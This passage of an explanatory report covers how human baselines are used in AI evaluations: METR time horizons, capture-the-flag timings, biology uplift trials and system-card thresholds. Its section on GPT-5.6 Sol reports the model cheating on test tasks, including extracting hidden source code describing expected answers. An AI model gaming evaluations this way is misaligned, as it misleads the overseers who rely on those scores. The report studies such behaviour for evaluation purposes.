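ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the trend more robust than the individual horizons. An error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR had, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the measured doubling time could be wrong.

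### Contractors and maintainers

The largest gap in METR's human data is between people who know a piece of software and people who do not. Kwa and colleagues compared the time that staff maintainers and outside contractors spent on five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors, who came from the pool that had supplied the HCAST times, took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes.

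The contractors were skilled, but some had to find out what a tool in the project was for before they could use it. Their unfamiliarity lengthened their times, much as A2's lack of practice raised that annotator's error rate on ImageNet. In both cases, inexperience made the program look better than people. If contractors need 90 minutes for a job that a maintainer does in five, a model that completes it gets credit for a 90-minute task.

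If this gap applied to every task, using maintainers' times would cut a two-hour horizon to between 7 and 24 minutes. That range is probably too low for METR's main tasks, which its staff designed to require little background knowledge. The comparison also covers only a few repairs.

The models' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', which makes sense because a model, like a contractor, starts without knowing the project. But the models had other difficulties too. The simplest issue for maintainers was adding short comments to ten files. It took them less than five minutes, but the models of the time failed at it in about 30 attempts.

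METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could complete in two hours. That is a reasonable baseline for deciding whether to give a self-contained job to a model or a contractor. It is less useful for judging how much a model could speed up an AI company's research, because the researchers the model would help or replace already know their own code.

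### The fastest team in a hacking contest

For cyber tasks, evaluators can get human times without hiring anyone. In capture-the-flag contests, teams look for weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 challenges from four such contests and rated each by its first-solve time, the time the fastest team took. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

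First-solve times ranked the challenges well by difficulty. Without hints, the 2024 models solved no challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, but they succeeded in most attempts at the easier ones.

The fastest team's time is a poor guide to how long a skilled person needs, because it depends on how many teams enter. Suppose teams typically need an hour for a challenge, with half of them taking between 30 minutes and two hours. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the fastest of ten teams will typically finish in about 13 minutes, and the fastest of 100 will finish the same challenge in about 5. Several members of a team can also work on it together, so their combined working time may be longer than the recorded time.

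The fastest team's time is a fair baseline for testing whether any human team can still beat a model, just as the best of eight candidates was for traffic signs. But it understates how much skilled work a model can do, because an ordinary competent team might need an hour or more for a challenge that the fastest team solves in 11 minutes. Reporting the model's limit as 11 minutes in a dangerous-capability evaluation therefore makes the model look safer than it is.

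*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) measured human working time using the median participant in a large contest called Cyber Apocalypse. The AI agents had a time horizon of about one hour of that person's effort. The best agent's ranking depended on which teams were counted. It finished in the top 10% of the 8,129 teams that registered, and in the top 21% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge.

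### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

A time horizon also depends on which of the model's attempts count as successes. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks in June 2026, before OpenAI released the model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

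METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | not stated |

The figures for discarded attempts come from R&D World, a trade publication that covered the evaluation. Discarding those attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals more than 19 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR had reported in January. The treatment of cheating can therefore affect the result more than the choice of which of several successive models to test.

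Each rule answers a slightly different question. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks as intended, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it never used. Discarding the attempts treats the model as METR treats people, whose attempts it leaves out when they break the rules. That works for a few participants who used a forbidden tool, but not for a model that cheats on many of the tasks that matter most. METR also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a horizon partly reflects how the evaluators wrote the test. (OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's account before publication.)

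### The update of November 2026

METR's next major update included longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

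In one test of judgement, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America noted that this method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

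Models had shown a similar weakness in 2025, when Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 "messy" features of real work, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. The average task had only about three of these features, while writing a good research paper would have at least nine. A model with an eight-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore cannot necessarily replace eight hours of a researcher's ordinary work.

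### The cost of timing people on long tasks

To measure a horizon of 30 hours, for example, evaluators would need many tasks of about that length. Suppose they want three successful human attempts on each of 30 such tasks, and people succeed half the time. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, this takes 180 attempts and 5,400 hours of work, more than twice the total of 2,529 hours of human work used for the 2025 paper. It would cost about $775,000 at $143.61 an hour, the engineer's salary that Kwa and colleagues used to compare the costs of people and models.

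Recruitment is also harder for long tasks, because few qualified people can spend most of a working week on an artificial task, and those who start may abandon it. Realistic long projects tend to have several acceptable outcomes, so experts may have to grade the results by hand.

Estimates become imprecise when evaluators have too few long tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already received an estimate of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, trusted this estimate less than the finding that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once.

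Cotra also questioned whether one person's working time remains a good measure of difficulty for much longer projects. Dividing an hour of debugging among several people would not help much, because the person doing it has to keep the whole problem in mind. A month-long software project can often be split into parts that different people or AI agents complete separately. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any size, although somebody would still have to divide up the work, which can itself be difficult. A colleague of Cotra's proposed rating tasks by how many days or weeks a large team would need. Evaluators would then have to time whole teams, which would make measured human baselines even more expensive to collect.

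## 2025 to 2026: randomised trials with novices

By spring 2025, leading models outscored most virologists on written questions, but no large study had tested whether such models helped beginners in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial that summer and found no clear benefit on its main measure. A study of written and computer-based tasks, using many of the same models, found a large benefit. The two results came out less than two weeks apart in February 2026.

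### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which had 153 participants. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so "novice" here means someone new to laboratory work, though not necessarily to biology.

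An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. The 76 in the control group had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

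The three core tasks represent the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used a harmless virus.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. This avoided the kind of dispute that followed OpenAI's 2024 study, which had named no primary measure. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from, and they judged success by laboratory measurements rather than specialists' opinions of a written plan. The researchers lowered one pass mark after the trial, but before they learned who had been in which group.

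| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

Only five people in the control group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

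The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on that task narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so one result at this level is only weak evidence.

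AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three.

### What the trial could detect

With so few people finishing, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. The calculation below is not from the paper. Suppose two groups of n people have true success rates p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄. A two-sided test at the usual 0.05 threshold has an 80% chance of detecting the difference when

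n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

With 76 people per group and a control success rate of 6.6%, a two-sided test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the success rate to about 22.5%. That is a rise of roughly 16 percentage points, to more than triple the control rate. The trial's own test was one-sided, so it checked only for a benefit and could detect a slightly smaller rise of 14 or 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the control rate with the two-sided test, the trial would have needed about 320 people per group.

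The researchers had expected the tasks to be easier. In their plan, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Their estimate that 53% of the control group would succeed at growing cells was close. But they expected 58.5% of that group to assemble the DNA correctly, and only 18% did.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. This is good evidence against a 16-point rise under these conditions, but a 6.6-point rise, which would double the control rate, lies just inside the interval.

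To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the rate of completing all three core tasks by 1.32. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the good result on growing cells can raise the estimates for tasks that few people completed. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

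### How the novices used AI

Before random assignment, all participants had four hours of training in using AI. The training covered writing prompts, uploading images and documents, and guarding against false answers, but did not use examples from the trial's tasks. People in the AI group then sent an average of 23 prompts a day.

About 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture or an unfamiliar machine might have got them better advice. The true figure may be lower, because the count leaves out images sent to Anthropic's Claude. It is also unclear how much more images would have helped. People who uploaded more images or used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but that comparison was not randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

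Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. On the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

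Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of success at growing cells. Based on the published counts, access to AI multiplied the odds by about 1.8. A control group of stronger or weaker novices could therefore have produced quite a different baseline.

### The forecasts

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

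| Median forecast of success on all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques are to learn, although 17 people are too few to support a general claim about virologists. Their two median forecasts imply that AI would increase success by about a third, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate. They were much worse at predicting the control group's success rate, which is a good reason to measure such a baseline instead of asking experts to estimate it.

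Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

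Most forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to show only slow progress, with the AI group's success rate reaching 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would be very unlikely to detect either change. It would need about 650 people per group to distinguish 11% from the control group's 6.6%.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory published the results of a much smaller laboratory test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how they randomly divided ten employees without laboratory experience into two groups of five and gave them a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five using only the internet.

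If AI had no effect, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the AI group about 26% of the time. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group's score does not measure what novices could do with the internet alone. The paper reports that three control participants had succeeded after a second attempt, but its counts add up to two. The pilot was more useful for planning later studies. An earlier version of the test used a model that accepted video and speech, and the model often told people to press a red button that their equipment did not have.

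### Novices on eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Ten people, mostly without a science background, answered questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47, who could program, did longer computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Each worked either with AI or without it.

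Participants with AI had 4.16 times the odds of getting an answer right (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears in the paper's abstract as 4.16 times "more accurate", but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The estimate for the six question sets is based on only ten people, however many questions they answered.

AI helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the 13-hour virology task, on which people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone attempting that task received a scientific paper describing the method, which probably left less for AI to add.

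Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On questions about human pathogens, for example, the novices averaged 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts scored higher on the fourth set, which covered common methods in molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

The conditions favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no AI. Extra time alone was not enough, since novices without AI had just as long and scored only 5.1% on VCT. But it could explain why novices with AI scored 5.5 points higher than the experts on that test. The lead is also small relative to the standard error, which is nearly 6 points for a score based on about 60 answers.

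Most of the novices who answered the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues do not state what incentives the experts had, so readers cannot compare the two groups' effort. A fairer test would give both groups the same time and pay, and would include experts with AI, who might do better than either group.

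This study also scored the models alone, which the 2024 uplift studies did not, and the models often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. The novices could have done better by submitting that model's answers unchanged, but they had several models to choose from and often could not tell which was right.

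People with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, by 27.8% to 21.1%. That result comes from only 18 questions, and some participants had found questions from the test online.

The models in this study had their usual safeguards. Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around them. The figure comes from an AI model's reading of participants' notes, so it includes anyone who did not mention a problem.

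### Why the two results differ

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a comparison of the two studies, attributes the difference to what they measured. Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge and reasoning, while the laboratory trial also tested physical skill. Someone answering a written question can copy a model's answer, and about 80% of the participants with AI asked for one at least once. Participants in the laboratory still had to carry out the model's advice themselves.

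This is probably part of the explanation, but the trial's results do not fully fit it. The largest gain came in growing cells, which depends heavily on practical technique. The DNA task required more analysis, but AI gave no clear advantage in completing it because the models of the time made too many mistakes with sequences.

The control groups also differed greatly in how well they could do without AI. Because VCT leaves out questions that a web search can answer, people who had only the web were bound to score low, which made AI's relative benefit look larger. In the laboratory, the control group could watch videos demonstrating the techniques, and more than half of the group learned to grow cells without AI.

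Scoring also contributed, because people could fail one written question and still succeed on the next, but failing any one of the three core tasks meant failing the trial's main measure. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had experience testing and prompting language models, whereas the laboratory trial gave its novices four hours of training intended to provide a common starting point.

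Neither study tested a novice who plans an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or a robotic laboratory carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* identifies this as the next important experiment, because handing over the lab work would remove much of the practical difficulty that held participants back in the trial.

The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because participants had only 156 hours and could not ask anyone for advice, even on a public forum. The trial also used models from 2025, so nobody can infer from it how much the stronger models of 2026 would help a beginner.

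### Lessons for future trials

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, set out five lessons from it in a post for METR. The first is that such trials take much longer than the days or weeks that companies usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict practical results. Between trials, developers would rely on the quicker tests, which is reasonable only if they can tighten a model's safeguards after release.

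The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding people to run the trial was harder than funding it, because the work took four staff more than a year.

Righetti also warns that a trial can understate what a model makes possible, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. He advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Finally, he argues that some of the most important threats, such as teams of experts using AI to design new weapons, will be much harder to study, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

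### Novices or experts

Critics of the trial also argue that novices are the wrong group to study. People who already know the field can ask better questions and recognise bad advice, so a model should become useful to them first. By the time it can guide a beginner through a whole project, it may have been helping trained people overcome their remaining obstacles for years. Past attackers also often had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science.

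The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. With these invented figures, experts would be the larger threat only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

A gap that large is possible. A real attack would involve many stages that the trial left out, and a novice who is somewhat worse at each would be far less likely to complete them all. If an expert had a 90% chance at each of ten stages and a novice 40%, the expert would be about 3,300 times as likely to finish. A trial with only novices cannot show whether AI would narrow or widen that gap.

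The critics are right that a failure to find a benefit for novices is weak evidence about the danger from trained people. But novice trials still show whether AI is increasing the number of people who could do this work at all. Neither laboratory trial included the large group between novices and trained people, such as biology graduates who have done some laboratory work but have not used the relevant techniques.

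Experts vary so much in experience that a small control group may not match the group with AI. One proposed solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half starting with AI. Researchers could then compare each expert's results with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten novices. The researchers would need two tasks of equal difficulty, and would have to make sure that what experts learned from AI on the first did not help them with the second.

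## 2025 to 2026: expert trials, thresholds and reporting rules in release decisions

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The human comparisons in these reports help the company decide who may use the model and with which safeguards. Most of the trials with people are small because they have to fit into the short period before a release.

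### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold based on a ratio

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included an uplift study. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, who had only the internet, averaged 25%, while participants who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%.

Anthropic judged the result by the ratio of the two scores, which was about 2.5. It had estimated how different amounts of uplift would change the number of people able to cause harm and the harm they might do, and concluded that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell below the rule-out threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to it to rule out the danger and released the model with stronger safeguards.

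The ratio depends as much on the control group as on the model. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the AI group would have produced a ratio of 4, and the trial could not have reached 5. If the control group had scored 22%, the same plans from the AI group would have crossed the lower threshold.

This sensitivity matters if a developer saves money by comparing new participants with the control group from an earlier trial. People were not randomly assigned between the two groups, so the new participants may be better qualified or more motivated. The internet also changes between trials. If people with a new model score 60% and the old control group scored 25%, the ratio is 2.4. It should be 3.0 if a new control group would have scored 20%, and 1.7 if it would have scored 35%. Any chance error in the old score also shifts every later comparison in the same direction, so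 three reassuring results against one control group are not three independent pieces of evidence.

### Mythos Preview: two trials in spring 2026

In February 2026, before testing Claude Mythos Preview that spring, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the most serious risks. According to *Section 2*, the new version put less weight on whether a model had crossed a single threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

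In one trial, participants tried to write a virology protocol, and graders counted critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make the work fail. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group averaged 0.27, and the best condition, in which Mythos Preview worked as an agent, averaged 0.68.

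People using Opus 4.6 had one more critical failure on average than people using its predecessor. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but differences between the participants could also explain the gap. If chance can produce a gap of 1.0 in the wrong direction, Mythos Preview's lead of 1.3 over Opus 4.5 is only weak evidence of improvement.

In the other trial, participants planned a complete biological attack scenario. They scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 without it, a ratio of 1.7. This was lower than the ratio in the Opus 4 trial, partly because the control group did better. Anthropic's reviewers judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

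In a separate red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour or abilities, a panel of more than a dozen experts questioned the model directly and gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4. Unlike an uplift study, the exercise had no comparison group doing the same work without the model, so the score reflects the experts' judgement of how much the model helped.

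### Two thresholds defined in words

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

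Neither definition contains a number, so Anthropic uses test scores as supporting evidence. For several tests it has set a level of "notable capability". Some of these levels come directly from human baselines:

| Test | Level Anthropic treats as notable | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
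| RNA prediction and design | 75th percentile of 57 people, then the best person | Above the 75th percentile on both parts |

The virology threshold has little effect on decisions about new models, since they all pass it easily. When a model does miss a level, Anthropic may discount the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports a score of 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, below both the notable level and the 0.81 of Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks, and did not consider the model any less capable. This conclusion was cautious, but a low score that the developer discounts cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

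Anthropic treats all its recent leading models as having CB-1 abilities, although it finds it hard to be sure they do. The harder decisions in 2026 were about CB-2.

### Mythos 5: generalists against specialists

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 after three exercises with human participants. In a chemistry trial, ten chemists with doctorates worked individually, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic called them non-experts, presumably because they did not specialise in weapons. External specialists graded their work. Most participants with the model received moderate help, and Anthropic reported a significant benefit over the control group.

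A control group of three gives a very imprecise average. If individual scores vary equally in both groups, the difference between the means would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A smaller benefit could still be important, but this trial would probably have missed it.

In the second exercise, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a heavy user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan.

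The third exercise had a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. It paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility.

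Anthropic called the generalist teams' first and second places its strongest evidence for CB-2 abilities, because they suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if specialist training made no difference, generalist teams would take the first two places 20% of the time by chance. Every team also used the model, so the exercise did not measure how far apart the two groups would have been without it. A clearer test would have included specialists and generalists working without the model, to show whether the model narrowed the gap between them.

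Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because the model extended users' flawed plans instead of challenging them and rarely produced new ideas. It described this judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. It made the model generally available as Fable 5, with added restrictions on advanced biology, and limited Mythos 5 to vetted users. The thresholds therefore help developers choose between several forms of release.

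### Mythos 5.1 and the objection to small panels

Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The reversal since June may be due as much to who was on each team as to the change of model.

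The red-team ratings varied even more. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0.

If the two chemists who agreed both gave a rating of 3, the panel's median was 3 and its mean was 2. Replacing one of them with someone who shared the third chemist's view would lower the median to 0. The chemists may have disagreed because they judged the model differently or because they used it differently. Anthropic reported that the model gave optimistic plans until users challenged them, and that people with relevant expertise caught more of its mistakes.

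Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. In September 2026, outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed, but objected that the conclusion depended heavily on subjective work by possibly fewer than ten experts. They also wanted a third party to examine Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

The objection to the panel's size is sound. Ten chemists would give a better estimate of how chemists in general rate the model, but they could still share a blind spot, and their ratings would still be opinions about how useful it was. An uplift study would measure usefulness more directly.

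Anthropic acknowledged that most people in the exercises used an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards, and that this version's weaknesses might be somewhat worse than the final model's. It said this modestly reduced its confidence. An outside firm ran the crop exercise, but that did not amount to reviewing Anthropic's conclusion.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave people and models data on RNA sequences and asked them to predict measurements and design high-scoring sequences. People had two to three hours, while each model attempt had up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources in monetary terms.

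Equal cost is only one way to make the test fair, but their concern has some support. In another version of the test, where models had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and reports from eight earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because the models received the extra resources and the reports together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gain. Anthropic rightly did not compare those scores with the human scores, since the people had not seen earlier attempts.

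### Mythos 5.2 and estimates of what people could do alone

Anthropic released the next version in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted the results of another 16-hour exercise, which had one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team with an expert in these viruses.

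In the crop and rare-earth exercises, Anthropic relied on people's estimates of how they would have done without the model:

| Model | People in the exercise | Estimate of work without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 6 biologists, each with a language-model expert | Graders: 40 to 95 working days, 72.5 on average |
| Mythos 5.1 | 5 biologists, each with a language-model expert | 7 of 9 participants: impossible |
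| Mythos 5.2 | 16 in each of two scenarios | Graders: 15 working days. 27 of 32 participants: impossible within 16 hours |

The difference between the graders' figures for Mythos 5 and its successor Mythos 5.2 probably reflects the tasks, the graders and the quality of the submissions. Read on a common scale, the figures would make Mythos 5 almost five times as useful as Mythos 5.2, which is implausible. The estimate of 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5 is a more useful comparison with Mythos 5.2's 15 days if the tasks and graders were similar.

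Nobody did the work without AI, so these estimates are not human baselines. Experts can badly misjudge how people would do without AI, as the virologists did when they forecast the control group's success in the novice laboratory trial. Participants who have just relied on a model for two days may also struggle to imagine how they would have managed without it.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He was not convinced that the method would detect a dangerous model in advance. Detection is harder when models improve in small steps. If five successive models each scored 20% higher than the one before, scores would end up about 2.5 times as high, although each comparison would show only a modest gain. Comparing each model with a fixed group of people as well as with its predecessor would show the total gain.

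### OpenAI's fixed comparison and its newer tests

Under OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline prevents the standard from rising each time better chatbots become available, but it is difficult to test against because nobody can give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

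The Critical level in cybersecurity depends mainly on what a model can do by itself, and less on a comparison with humans. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model had reached this level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

GPT-5.6 Sol had already outscored experts on biology questions, so OpenAI can no longer rule out much by comparing its leading models with experts on such questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests for the High level from those for the Critical level. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

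For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas using a version without safeguards. Turner quoted their conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, so the result is evidence about what such an attacker could get easily. It is much weaker evidence about what a specialist could get by asking precise questions for weeks, and two experts are too few to show how much the result depends on who is asking.

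Another new test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could complete without help. The project covered several weeks of work, including designing the experiment, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI had not yet decided what score would be worrying, so the results could help track progress between models but could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

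OpenAI also used outside testers. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found that an early version, tested with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous genetic material. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had always refused. The 18 days between access and the final report were enough to find and correct this fault, but far too few to repeat the eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

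### STREAM and the 2014 ImageNet experiment

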